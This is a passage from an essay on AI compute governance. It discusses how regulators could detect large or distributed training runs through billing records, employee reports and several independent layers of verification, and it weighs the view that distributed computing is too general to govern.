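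Still, a strong model from a company that has never reported a large run gives a regulator reason to request the company's account of its training compute. The regulator can compare that account with invoices, which companies in most countries have to keep for years. By this stage it no longer has to pick the customer out of thousands of leases. Providers may have deleted their power and network readings by then, but the billing records should still exist.

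That may be soon enough to impose a fine or require safety tests, but not to prevent harm from a dangerous model. Barnett notes that a model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train and only a few to run. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. If the developer keeps the model secret, there may be no release to investigate.

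### Is distributed computing too general to govern?

Sceptics can argue that distributed computing is a general capability, like encryption. Banks, hospitals and film studios use the same chips and networks, and researchers keep publishing better ways to train over slow connections. On this view, any rule strict enough to catch every pooled run would have to cover a large part of the economy.

Barnett takes the danger seriously but concludes that governments should start tracking chips now, because they may not recognise when it becomes too late. He classifies advances in distributed training as difficult to reverse. Progress in training methods, which he considers almost impossible to reverse, may be the bigger problem for compute thresholds in the long run. If efficiency triples every year, a model that takes 10^25 FLOP today will take 10^24 in about two years. A developer could then train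 it in 90 days on about 325 H100s from one provider, without pooling.

For runs that are still large, the main answer to the sceptics is to combine several kinds of evidence. Baker and colleagues propose six independent layers of verification for international agreements, including whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work. Suppose four layers each have a 30% chance of revealing a run. If they are truly independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

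$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$$

The 30% figure is invented, and for rented chips the layers are only partly independent. Customer checks, contracts and payment records all depend on knowing the customer's true identity, so one convincing front company could weaken all three. An employee's report and the finished model's performance don't depend on the identity the customer gave, so they are the layers most worth adding to the providers' records. However, an employee has to decide to speak, and the model's performance may be known too late.
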